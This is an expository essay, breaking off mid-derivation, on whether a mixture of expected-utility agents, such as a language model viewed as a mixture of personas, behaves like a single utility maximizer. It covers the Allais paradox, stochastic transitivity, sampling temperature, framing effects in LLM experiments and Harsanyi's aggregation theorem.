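If a system's choice frequencies violate independence, it can't be a fixed mixture of expected-utility maximizers, but it might be a single maximizer with noise. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) compares these two models on the common ratio effect, a simple form of the Allais paradox. People choose between a sure payment and a chance of a larger one, and then between the same two options with both probabilities scaled down by the same factor. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 percent chose the sure payment, but only 35 percent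 chose the smaller payment after the scaling.

In a mixture of expected-utility maximizers, the randomness is in the utilities of the prizes. Scaling down the probabilities multiplies both sides of every agent's comparison by the same number, so the share should have stayed at 80 percent. Many experimenters instead assume one agent with one utility function and add an independent random error to each lottery's expected utility. Scaling down then shrinks the difference between the lotteries but leaves the errors unchanged, so the choices move towards 50/50.

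Echenique and Tserenjigmid give an example in which $10 has utility 8, $30 has utility 12, and the error added to each option's expected utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. A sure $10 is worth 8 and a 90 percent chance of $30 is worth 10.8. The two errors can differ by at most 2, which is less than the gap of 2.8, so the agent never takes the $10. If we divide both probabilities by four, the options are worth 2 and 2.7, and the agent chooses the chance of $10 about 21 percent of the time. The choice frequencies violate linearity even though the underlying utility function is standard.

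They consider adding the errors a poor way to combine expected utility with random choice, because the resulting preferences almost never satisfy independence. The errors can also make the agent choose a lottery that is worse than another at every level of prize. A mixture of agents who all prefer more money to less never does that, so such choices are a sign of noise.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend testing only whether the same option has majority support before and after the scaling, so that this noise isn't mistaken for a violation of expected utility. Noise can pull a share of 80 percent down towards 50, but not below it, so Kahneman and Tversky's result fails the test. The share taking the safer payment fell in 79 percent of 143 earlier experiments, but the majority changed in that direction in only 41 percent, and in the opposite direction in 7 percent. In a newer set of experiments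 with a wider range of prizes and probabilities, the majority changed in each direction 10 percent of the time. The effect thus depends a good deal on the lotteries, but where the majority does change, neither a fixed mixture of expected-utility maximizers nor one maximizer with independent errors can explain it.

### Three agents and a cycle

A fixed mixture can still break transitivity. Suppose three component agents have equal weight and rank three options as follows.

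- Agent 1: A > B > C
- Agent 2: B > C > A
- Agent 3: C > A > B

Each agent can be an expected-utility maximizer, for example with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for its first, second and third choices. Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. When offered two options at a time, the mixture chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with component agents in place of voters.

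The mathematician Kenneth May thought that the same kind of cycle could arise within one person who judges options by several criteria. In an experiment described in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004), he asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was the most intelligent, followed by y and then z. The order for beauty was y, z, x, and for wealth it was z, x, y. Seventeen students, or 27 percent, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May attributed this to their choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued from such cycles that utility theory can't describe many people's economic preferences even approximately.

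The redraw rule gives a rival explanation. A student who picked one criterion at random for each question, with equal chances, would produce May's cycle with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30 percent, which is close to what May found. The reverse cycle would have probability 1/27, so about two of the 62 students should have produced it, and none did. The absence of reverse cycles is weak evidence that the students counted criteria, since zero is not surprising when about two are expected.

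Economists define transitivity for choice probabilities in several ways. Let P(A over B) be the probability of taking A when the menu is A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity, as *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) states it, requires P(A over C) to be at least 1/2 whenever P(A over B) and P(B over C) both are. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C), in the same cases, to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. The three-agent mixture fails both conditions, because P(A over B) and P(B over C) are 2/3 but P(A over C) is only 1/3.

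The strong condition fails much more easily. If we remove agent 2 and give agent 1 a weight of 0.6 and agent 3 a weight of 0.4, P(A over B) is 1, because both agents prefer A to B, and P(B over C) is 0.6. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require P(A over C) to be 1. Agent 3 prefers C to A, so P(A over C) is only 0.6, which still satisfies the weak condition.

In the 1950s, the economist Andreas Papandreou tested one part of the strong condition. He had 18 students choose repeatedly between bundles of tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert, two of each, or one game and three concerts. According to Moscati, Papandreou could not reject the condition in at least 704 of 810 cases. Cycles were unlikely with these menus because the bundles range from mostly basketball to mostly music. A majority cycle among three such bundles requires some weight on agents who rank the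 balanced bundle last, and probably few people prefer both extremes to the middle.

A failure of weak stochastic transitivity does not imply that anyone has intransitive preferences. In the three-agent mixture, every choice comes from an agent with transitive preferences. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) makes the same point about earlier experiments. It re-examines Tversky's 1969 data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals thought to choose intransitively, and finds much of the data consistent with random draws from transitive rankings.

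### Two meanings of "random utility"

The name "random utility" covers both a mixture of rankings and a single ranking with independent noise, but only the noise model guarantees strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose each option has one fixed utility v, and each choice adds an independent error from the same distribution to every option. Then P(A over B) depends only on the difference v(A) − v(B), and rises with it. If v(A) ≥ v(B) ≥ v(C), the difference between A and C is at least as large as the difference between A and B or between B and C, so P(A over C) is at least as large as P(A over B) and P(B over C). For example, suppose the utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and an option ahead by d is chosen with the logit probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Then P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both about 73 percent, and P(A over C) is about 88 percent.

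A language model would be of this kind if it had one utility for each option and turned the utilities into probabilities with the logit formula. If it is instead a posterior-weighted mixture of agents, the mixture-of-rankings model applies, and its choices need not satisfy any degree of stochastic transitivity.

The two meanings of "random utility" are easy to confuse. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) tested 308 people on repeated choices between lotteries. They define random utility as a probability distribution over rankings, but they say it implies stochastic transitivity because models with an added random error do. The three-agent mixture is a random utility model by their definition, yet it would fail their test for stochastic transitivity.

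Saying that errors are "added" to utility does not specify a model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that with finitely many options, any random utility can be written as a fixed part plus an error, provided the errors may depend on one another. Even independent errors do not guarantee transitivity if their distributions differ. Suppose A's utility is 2, 4 or 9, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances and independently of each other. All three options have an average utility of 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

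Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based pairs of lotteries on this effect, known as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preferences among their subjects. People who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to pay more would show such cycles even with no randomness in their preferences.

### The triangle condition

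Although a fixed mixture can produce cycles, it can't produce them at any strength. For three options,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

A ranking can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons, because satisfying all three would put A above itself. Each agent therefore adds at most twice its weight to the sum. The weights add up to 1, so the sum is at most 2. The same argument with the comparisons reversed shows that the sum is at least 1. The three-agent mixture reaches the upper limit, since 3 × 2/3 = 2.

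Suppose a system chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.9. These probabilities sum to 2.7, but the sum cannot exceed 2 for any fixed mixture of transitive agents, regardless of their number or preferences. Either some agents are intransitive, the weights changed between questions, or the system doesn't choose by drawing an agent and following its preferences.

With up to five options, the condition is also sufficient. If it holds for every three options, in both directions around the cycle, some mixture of rankings fits all the pairwise frequencies. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* states this result and applies the definition to people, animals and language models. With six or more options, further inequalities must hold too. If the options are sure prizes, every agent in the fitted mixture can be an expected-utility maximizer,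 because any ranking of sure prizes fits some utility function. If they are lotteries, the frequencies must also be linear.

Neither the triangle condition nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The three-agent mixture meets the triangle condition but fails weak stochastic transitivity. Conversely, suppose P(A over B) and P(B over C) are 0.9 and P(A over C) is 0.6. The majorities are transitive, but the triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which violates the triangle condition. A researcher who tests for weak stochastic transitivity instead of the triangle condition can therefore reject a genuine mixture or accept a system that can't be one.

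Testing it takes many repetitions. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with damage to the front of the brain, the researchers used 15 choices for each of the ten pairs from five items. A single pass through three pairs says very little. If the system redraws for each pair, the chance of a cycle in either direction is

p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

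where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three probabilities in the triangle condition. Given that they add up to between 1 and 2, this chance is never above 1/3. Even the three-agent mixture, which reaches that maximum, looks transitive two times out of three. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) draw a similar lesson from their own analysis of random choice procedures: a small number of cycles doesn't show that somebody has stable transitive preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

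### Taking the most popular option

The top-choice rule turns these frequencies into definite choices. In the three-agent mixture, 2/3 of the weight favors A over B, so the rule always chooses A. For the same reason, it always chooses B over C and C over A. No utility function fits these choices, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). Independence still holds, at least for pairs, because mixing both options with the same third lottery doesn't change the weight favoring each.

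With more agents, the rule can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, as McGarvey (1953) proved for majority voting in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*. Two agents of equal weight, one ranking A>B>C>D and the other D>C>A>B, agree that A is better than B and cancel out on every other pair. By adding such pairs of agents, we can choose the winner of each comparison separately.

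Larger menus cause a different problem. Suppose agents with a total weight of 0.4 rank A>B>C, agents with 0.35 rank B>C>A, and agents with 0.25 rank C>B>A. In pairwise choices under the top-choice rule, B beats both A and C, and C beats A, so the choices are transitive and A comes last. With all three options available, A wins because the agents who rank it last split their weight between B and C. A utility maximizer that chooses B over A would never switch to A because C became available.

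Lowering a language model's sampling temperature moves it from the drawing rules towards the top-choice rule. Sampling at temperature τ raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing and a lower one favours the most probable option. Applying this to the three-agent mixture's choices between pairs gives the following results.

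| Temperature | Probability of the majority option in each pair | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 0.315 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 3.0 |

At a temperature of about 0.3, the frequencies therefore become 0.9 each, which no fixed mixture can produce when sampled directly. This mixture's frequencies already sum to the limit of 2, so any temperature below 1 pushes the sum above it. A researcher who applies the triangle condition to a language model should sample at a temperature of 1, because otherwise a true mixture may fail the condition.

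Low temperatures can also be useful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied generative models that outperform every expert whose behaviour they learned from. Like any such mixture, a model that imitates equally weighted experts scores only their average when sampled directly, so it can't outperform them all. At a low temperature it in effect takes a majority vote, which can remove mistakes that only a few experts make in any given position.

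To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on records of human chess games, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to less diversity in its training games. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where a single blunder could decide the game.

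The chess players mostly share the goal of winning and differ in the mistakes they make, so a vote can help find the best move. The agents in the three-agent mixture make no mistakes but want different things, and the cycle arises because they have no common goal. Whether a low temperature makes a mixture behave more or less like a utility maximizer therefore depends on why its agents disagree.

The cycle also depends on how the weights are spread. In the three-agent example, only agent 2 prefers B to A, so A beats B only if agent 2's weight is below 1/2. A different agent is outvoted on each of the other two pairs, so the cycle exists only while all three weights are below 1/2. Once any agent in a mixture has more than half the weight, its favourite wins on every menu, and the top-choice rule maximizes that agent's expected utility exactly. A single prompt that raises an agent's weight from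 0.5 to 0.8 can cause this.

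## When the question itself changes the weights

A mixture with fixed weights satisfies a version of independence, but a posterior-weighted mixture rarely has fixed weights. The menu and its wording are part of the context, so they can be evidence about which component agent fits. If two menus produce different weights, the mixture can violate independence even though every agent in it obeys the axiom.

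### Two consistent agents and an inconsistent mixture

The following menus use the figures from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiment.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Menu 1 | $3,000 for sure | $4,000 with probability 0.8 |
| Menu 2 | $3,000 with probability 0.25 | $4,000 with probability 0.2 |

Each option on menu 2 gives a one-in-four chance of the matching option from menu 1, and otherwise nothing. Independence therefore requires an agent that chooses the safer option on one menu to choose the safer option on the other.

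Suppose the mixture contains a bold agent, whose utility for x dollars is x, and a cautious agent, whose utility is √x. Their expected utilities are as follows.

| | Menu 1, safer | Menu 1, riskier | Menu 2, safer | Menu 2, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold agent | 3,000 | 3,200 | 750 | 800 |
| Cautious agent | 54.8 | 50.6 | 13.7 | 12.6 |

The bold agent takes the riskier option from both menus and the cautious agent takes the safer option from both, so each satisfies independence. Suppose the cautious agent normally has a weight of 0.1, and the word "sure" in menu 1 raises it to 0.9. A system that draws a new agent for each menu takes the safer option 90 percent of the time from menu 1 and 10 percent of the time from menu 2. With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, it takes the sure $3,000 and then the riskier option from menu 2, which is the common-ratio pattern. The top-choice rule produces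 this pattern every time, although neither agent ever does. A draw-once system given both menus in one conversation would act as the same agent throughout, so its violation would appear only across separate conversations.

Raising the cautious agent's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 turns odds of 1:9 into 9:1, so the word would have to be 81 times as likely under the cautious agent as under the bold one. But a mixture can match Kahneman and Tversky's shares of 80 and 35 percent for the safer option if the change of menu shifts the odds by a factor of only about 7.4. The majority then switches from the safer option to the riskier one, so the mixture fails the majority test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend, a test that every fixed mixture passes.

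The averaging rule shows the same reversal if the utilities are on a suitable common scale. Let both agents assign 0 to nothing and 1 to $4,000. The bold agent then values $3,000 at 0.75, and the cautious agent values it at √0.75, or about 0.866. The weighted sums are:

Menu 1, safer: 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.866 = 0.854

Menu 1, riskier: 0.8

Menu 2, safer: 0.25 × (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.866) = 0.190

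Menu 2, riskier: 0.2

The rule chooses the sure $3,000 from menu 1 and the riskier option from menu 2. On this scale, the choice switches when the cautious agent's weight crosses 0.43. If we average x and √x without rescaling them, the bold agent's utilities are so much larger that the cautious agent needs a weight of about 0.98 to change the choice, so raising its weight to 0.9 has no effect.

A prompt can move a real model between agents rather like these two. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) fitted a utility function x^ρ to the choices of Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. With a neutral prompt, ρ was close to 1, as it is for the bold agent. When the prompt described the model as afraid, ρ fell below 1, toward the cautious agent's 0.5, and the model almost never gambled. Under that prompt, the model also gave too little weight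 to high probabilities, so it was not exactly an expected-utility maximizer.

An argument from online discussions of AI safety generalizes the example. Suppose a system maximizes u in one circumstance and v in another, where u ranks X above Y and v ranks Y above X. In the first circumstance, we offer X or Y, and the system takes X. In the second, we offer a choice between two coin tosses, one for X or Z and the other for Y or Z. The system takes the toss that includes Y, although independence requires it to take the one that includes X, since it chose X over Y before.

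The argument assumes that the circumstance changes with the menu. If the system alternated between u and v for reasons unrelated to the menu, its long-run choice frequencies would still be linear, as they are for a fixed mixture. But under the averaging rule, any menu-driven shift that alters the averaged preferences will break independence somewhere, though perhaps only on lotteries that nobody offers. This is because two agents with different preferences always disagree strictly about some pair of lotteries, and the same is true of two weighted averages that represent different preferences.

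### Adding an option

Menu-dependent weights can also change how the system ranks two options when a third is added. Suppose a system is choosing between a quiet flat and a central flat. An agent with weight 0.4 cares most about quiet, and an agent with weight 0.6 cares most about location, so the system ranks the central flat first. We then add a third flat that is as quiet as the first but damp. Neither agent would choose it. But a list with two quiet flats may look like the list of somebody who values quiet, and if that raises the first agent's weight to 0.6, the system ranks the original quiet flat first.

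The reversal occurs under the top-choice rule, and also under averaging if each agent gives its preferred flat 1 and the other original flat 0. Under the redraw rule, the quiet flat's share rises from 40 to 60 percent, which regularity rules out for any fixed mixture. In the previous section, an extra option changed the winner under the top-choice rule by splitting the weight behind its rivals, but here the damp flat has no weight behind it.

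Psychologists know this as the attraction effect. *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) explains it with two fixed rankings whose probabilities may depend on the menu in any way. Manzini and Mariotti prove that this model leaves the numerical probabilities free but still restricts which options are certain, possible or impossible. For example, at most two options on any menu can ever be chosen. As long as both rankings keep some weight, an option that neither puts first on a small menu also stays unchosen when the menu grows. Adding the damp flat can therefore raise the quiet flat's share from 40 percent to 60, but could not have raised it from zero.

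These restrictions depend on there being few agents. In *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2015) study decisions that combine the preferences of several selves. They find that even a fully specified theory of how the preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves. A language model may have learned thousands of personas, so calling it a mixture with context-dependent weights predicts very little until somebody specifies which personas are in it or what changes the weights.

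### Menus as evidence

Some of these reversals are sensible. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells a story that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. A waiter offers a diner steak or fish, and the diner orders fish. The waiter then returns and says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak. The diner believes that only good restaurants serve snails and that bad ones ruin steak, so learning about the snails makes the diner more confident in the steak.

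The diner can be modeled as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Suppose a good steak has utility 1, a bad steak 0, and fish 0.6 in any restaurant. If the kitchen is equally likely to be good or bad, steak has expected utility 0.5, so the diner orders fish. If snails are four times as likely to be on a good restaurant's menu as on a bad one's, learning that they are on the menu raises the probability of a good kitchen to 0.8. Steak then has expected utility 0.8, so the diner orders steak. Ordering steak is a different lottery before and after the waiter's correction, so the diner has not violated independence.

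An agent that is unsure which utility function is right can reason in the same way. Suppose an assistant has to choose a restaurant for someone from their own shortlist of a steakhouse and a noodle bar, and gives a probability of 0.8 that the person eats meat. A meat-eater would value the steakhouse at 1 and the noodle bar at 0.6, while a vegetarian would value them at 0 and 0.9. The expected utility is 0.8 for the steakhouse and 0.66 for the noodle bar. If the person then adds a vegetarian café to the list, and vegetarians are four times as likely to do that, the odds that the person eats meat fall from 4:1 to 1:1. The expected utility is now 0.5 for the steakhouse and 0.75 for the noodle bar. Adding the café has reversed the ranking of the other two, and an assistant that ignored this evidence would serve the person badly.

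So much depends on how the menu came about, because a shortlist that somebody wrote is evidence about that person, unlike one an experimenter drew at random. The word "sure" could be a clue that a client is nervous about risk, but on menu 1 it only means that one of the probabilities is 1, which the numbers already show. An 81-to-1 shift in the odds would be a wild overreaction to it.

A commenter in the online discussion *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* proposed a way to separate the two kinds of shift. The agent first learns about all the options, and is then offered a menu drawn from them. If the extra option mattered only as information, it should stop mattering, because the agent already has that information. A diner who already knows that the kitchen cooks snails will order steak whether or not snails are on the menu. The commenter could think of no reasonable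 preference that would fail this test.

But one of Amartya Sen's examples does seem to fail it. At a party, a guest takes a pear from a tray of several pears and one apple, but would have taken an apple if there had been two, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. Telling the guest in advance about every fruit in the kitchen makes no difference, since the rule concerns what is on the tray. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish this case from the diner's. The guest's standard for judging an option refers to the menu, while the diner's does not, and the menu only gives the diner information relevant to applying it. Another of Sen's examples is like the diner's. A woman accepts a new acquaintance's invitation to coffee, then declines when he adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, because the second offer tells her what sort of person he is.

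### When only the wording changes

Language models also change their choices when a question is reworded with no new facts. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose, for example, between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Other prompts described the sure option as 400 people dying. Under this loss wording, the six models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, from 84 to 5 percent.

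The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, so if the models do draw agents, these percentages are the agents' weights. In that case, the wording moved nearly all of Llama's weight from agents that prefer the safe option to agents that prefer the gamble. All six models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite another 2026 comparison, which covered 20 models. In it, this kind of wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models.

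They also let the models read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. If the wording had mattered only as a clue to missing facts, the cards should have reduced its effect. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 with four. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 60 points with no cards to 36 with two, but rose to 66 with four. The cards are an imperfect test because most of them counted against the gamble, which alone would push a model towards the safe option under either wording.

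When models give advice, the wording of a question mostly affects whether they commit to an answer. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 240 high-stakes decisions in medicine, finance, careers and law. They stated the same odds either as a chance of success or as a chance of not succeeding, and the models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer differed between the two wordings in 32 percent of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.6 percent. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. In a follow-up test, putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the rate of changed answers from 34 to 7 percent. Restating a probability adds no facts, so most of the original difference must have come from the wording.

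One could defend even this as a response to evidence. A user who writes about the chance of failure may be more worried than one who writes about the chance of success, and an adviser who doesn't know the user's attitude to risk might reasonably take the wording into account. The same defence covers Tak and colleagues' frightened model, since a prompt that describes a frightened character is fairly direct evidence about which character to play. The defence is much weaker in the case of the 600 people, because the user's mood has no bearing on how many of them live or how much their lives are worth.

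### Putting the context into the outcome

A defender of the mixture can also deny that the two menus offer the same outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 feels worse than winning nothing on a long shot, so perhaps a full description of the outcome should include what the system turned down. Let utility equal the number of dollars, except that winning nothing when a sure $3,000 was available has utility −2,000. The gamble on menu 1 is then worth 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 2,800, which is less than 3,000. The options on menu 2 are still worth 750 and 800. The top-choice and averaging rules pick the sure $3,000 from menu 1 and the riskier option from menu 2, and one utility function now fits both choices.

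The new description helps less if the system draws its agents at random. The description removes the conflict between the menus, but the system still chooses each option on menu 1 some of the time, and a maximizer does that only when the options have equal expected utility.

An agent can satisfy the axioms over the fuller outcomes and still look inconsistent over the plain ones. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that agents whose utility also depends on what the rejected option would have yielded can make intransitive choices between plain lotteries. In the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, for example, lottery A is more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. An agent that gets utility 1 for doing better than the rejected option, and 0 otherwise, maximizes expected utility by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

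It is hard to know how much of the menu to include in an option's description. If we include all of it, "steak from a two-item menu" and "steak from a four-item menu" become different options, and no option ever appears on two menus. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that no choices can then violate the usual consistency conditions, so the conditions are no longer of interest.

We can measure the loss of content by counting possible patterns of choices. Take menu 1 and nine more menus that divide its probabilities by 2, 3 and so on up to 10. With one choice from each menu and no ties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns.

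| What the description of an outcome includes | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| Money only | 2 |
| Money, and whether a sure option was available | 4 |
| Money, and the exact menu | 1,024 |

Unlike the last row, the middle row can still be refuted, because it predicts that the nine menus without a sure option will all produce the same kind of choice. A system that took the safer option after dividing by 2 and the riskier one after dividing by 4 would refute it.

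Bhattacharyya and colleagues take a middle course of this kind. They distinguish two choices of the same option only where they differ in a feature that matters to the agent. For the party guest, an apple becomes either "the last apple" or "one apple of several", which makes the guest's choices consistent again. Other economists have deleted the last apple from the menu, reasoning that manners forbid taking it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find this too rigid, because a guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango despite the rudeness.

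All these repairs require knowing what the agent cares about. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as aims, values or norms. An apparent inconsistency might mean that the agent is incoherent, or only that the observer has described the options badly.

With a mixture we have that outside information, at least in theory, because we know the component agents' utility functions. The diner cared about the quality of the steak before the waiter came back, so "steak from a good kitchen" is a fair description of what the diner wanted. The bold and cautious agents care only about money, so neither assigns a utility of −2,000 to missing a sure thing. A system that did would pay up to $200 to have the sure $3,000 taken off menu 1, because the gamble would then be worth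 3,200 instead of 2,800. Neither component agent, choosing for itself, would pay anything for that, because the bold agent would take the gamble anyway and the cautious agent wants the $3,000.

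## Averaging the agents' utilities instead of drawing one

Drawing an agent at random doesn't give a utility maximizer, and neither, in general, does a vote on the agents' first choices. Averaging does, as long as the weights stay fixed and the agents agree on the probabilities. An option's weighted sum of expected utilities equals the expected value of a single utility function,

U(o) = w₁·u₁(o) + … + wₙ·uₙ(o)

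because it makes no difference whether we add across agents first or across outcomes first. In the running example, where A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and 0.8 for agent 1 and 0, 1 and 0.8 for agent 2, equal weights make C the best option. The rule ranks every lottery by its expected U, so it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If every weight is positive, its choices are never Pareto-dominated either, since an alternative that was better for one agent and worse for none would have a higher score.

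### Harsanyi's theorem

Averaging is also the only rule with both of these properties. Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that a group that maximizes expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of their utilities. He offered this as a justification for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Greaves sets out the premises in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

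1. The group's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each member's ranking obeys them too.
3. If every member ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers L, so does the group. This is the Pareto principle.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that the set-up also assumes the members agree on the probability of every prize, because they all face the same lotteries.

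The proof is short enough to sketch.

1. Describe each lottery by the list of the members' expected utilities for it. In the running example, C has the list (0.8, 0.8) and a coin toss between A and B has the list (0.5, 0.5).
2. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's expected utility is therefore some function F of the list alone.
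3. Blend two lotteries with lists y and z, in proportions q and 1 − q. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the blend has the list q·y + (1 − q)·z. The group is an expected-utility maximizer as well, so F(q·y + (1 − q)·z) = q·F(y) + (1 − q)·F(z).
4. A function that preserves blends in this way is a weighted sum of the entries in the list, plus a constant that affects no choice. If two lotteries differ only for agent i, the Pareto principle makes agent i's weight positive.

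Suppose we add a fourth option worth 0.5 to both agents. Each agent is indifferent between this option and a coin toss over A and B. The group must be indifferent too, so its utility for the new option is halfway between its utilities for A and B. The group cannot rate the option higher for treating the agents equally.

### The missing common scale

Harsanyi's theorem implies that weights exist but doesn't supply them. A posterior weight is only a probability, so it doesn't provide the common scale that the agents' utilities lack. As Greaves notes, a sum that represents the group's ranking with one choice of scales generally won't represent it with another.

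Multiplying all of agent 1's utilities by 5 leaves its preferences unchanged, but at equal weights A now scores 2.5, B scores 0.5 and C scores 2.4, so the averaging rule picks A instead of C. A overtakes C once the multiplier exceeds 4. With the original utilities, evidence favouring agent 1 by 4:1 would also bring A level with C, because the rule uses only the product of an agent's weight and its scale. Bayes' rule determines only the weight, so the scale has to be set some other way.

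A common proposal is to rescale every agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) attributes to Florian Brandl a theorem that leads to a sum of utilities rescaled this way, which economists call relative utilitarianism. The utilities in the running example are already on this scale. But the result depends on the worst and best outcomes anyone considers. Suppose agent 1 assigns −9 to a fourth outcome, D, and agent 2 assigns it 0. After rescaling, agent 1's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.98. At equal weights the averages are 0.5 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.89 for C, so the rule picks B.

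If the system uses one fixed list of outcomes, it still maximizes a single function, though a somewhat arbitrary one. If it recalculates the range for each menu, adding D to a menu can change its choice from C to B, which no utility maximizer would do.

Greaves writes about a different dispute over scales. Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark object that Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" probably didn't refer to one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was entitled to use these utilities to make it precise. The objection matters little for a mixture, because its utilities only have to describe what the component agents would choose.

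### When the agents' beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, which the component agents may not have. Suppose agent 1 gives an event E a probability of 0.9 and agent 2 gives it 0.1. They are offered a gamble in which, if E happens, agent 1 gains one unit of utility and agent 2 loses one, with the reverse if it doesn't. Each agent also loses 0.1 units by taking part.

| | If E happens | If it doesn't | Expected utility |
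|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (probability of E: 0.9) | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Agent 2 (probability of E: 0.1) | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Averaged utility, averaged belief (0.5) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both agents want the gamble, but a system that averages their beliefs and their utilities separately turns it down. The averaged belief doesn't affect the decision, because the averaged utility is −0.1 whether or not E happens.

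The averaging rule as we have defined it adds up the agents' expected utilities, each calculated with the agent's own beliefs. It gives the gamble 0.7 and accepts. It thereby respects the agents' unanimous preference, but it no longer has one utility function for outcomes. At equal weights, what happens if E occurs counts 0.45 times for agent 1 and 0.05 times for agent 2, and what happens otherwise counts the other way round. The system would rather have A than B if E occurs, and B than A if it doesn't. It maximizes expected utility only if we let the utility of A depend on whether E happened, even though neither agent's utility does. (A theorem by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which belongs with the question of keeping to a plan, describes how such a system's priorities follow the agents' predictions.)

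Several impossibility theorems show that this conflict is general. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) assumes that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. It also requires the group to adopt any belief its members all share and to satisfy the Pareto principle. It proves that a group meeting these conditions must take its beliefs from a single member.

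Philippe Mongin proved a theorem in 1995 for Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which agents have their own probabilities instead of being given them. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) summarizes it. Suppose the members' beliefs and utilities differ enough, and the group must also be an expected-utility maximizer of this kind. If the group only has to respect unanimous strict preferences, its probabilities or its utilities must be those of one member. If it has to satisfy the stronger Pareto principle in Harsanyi's third premise, no such group can exist. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had published a two-person version in 1989, in a simpler framework than Savage's.

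The gamble is enough to show where the trouble comes from. Let the group give E probability p, and give agent 1's utilities weight w and agent 2's weight 1 − w. If taking part costs each agent c, the group's expected utility for the gamble is

(2p − 1)(2w − 1) − c

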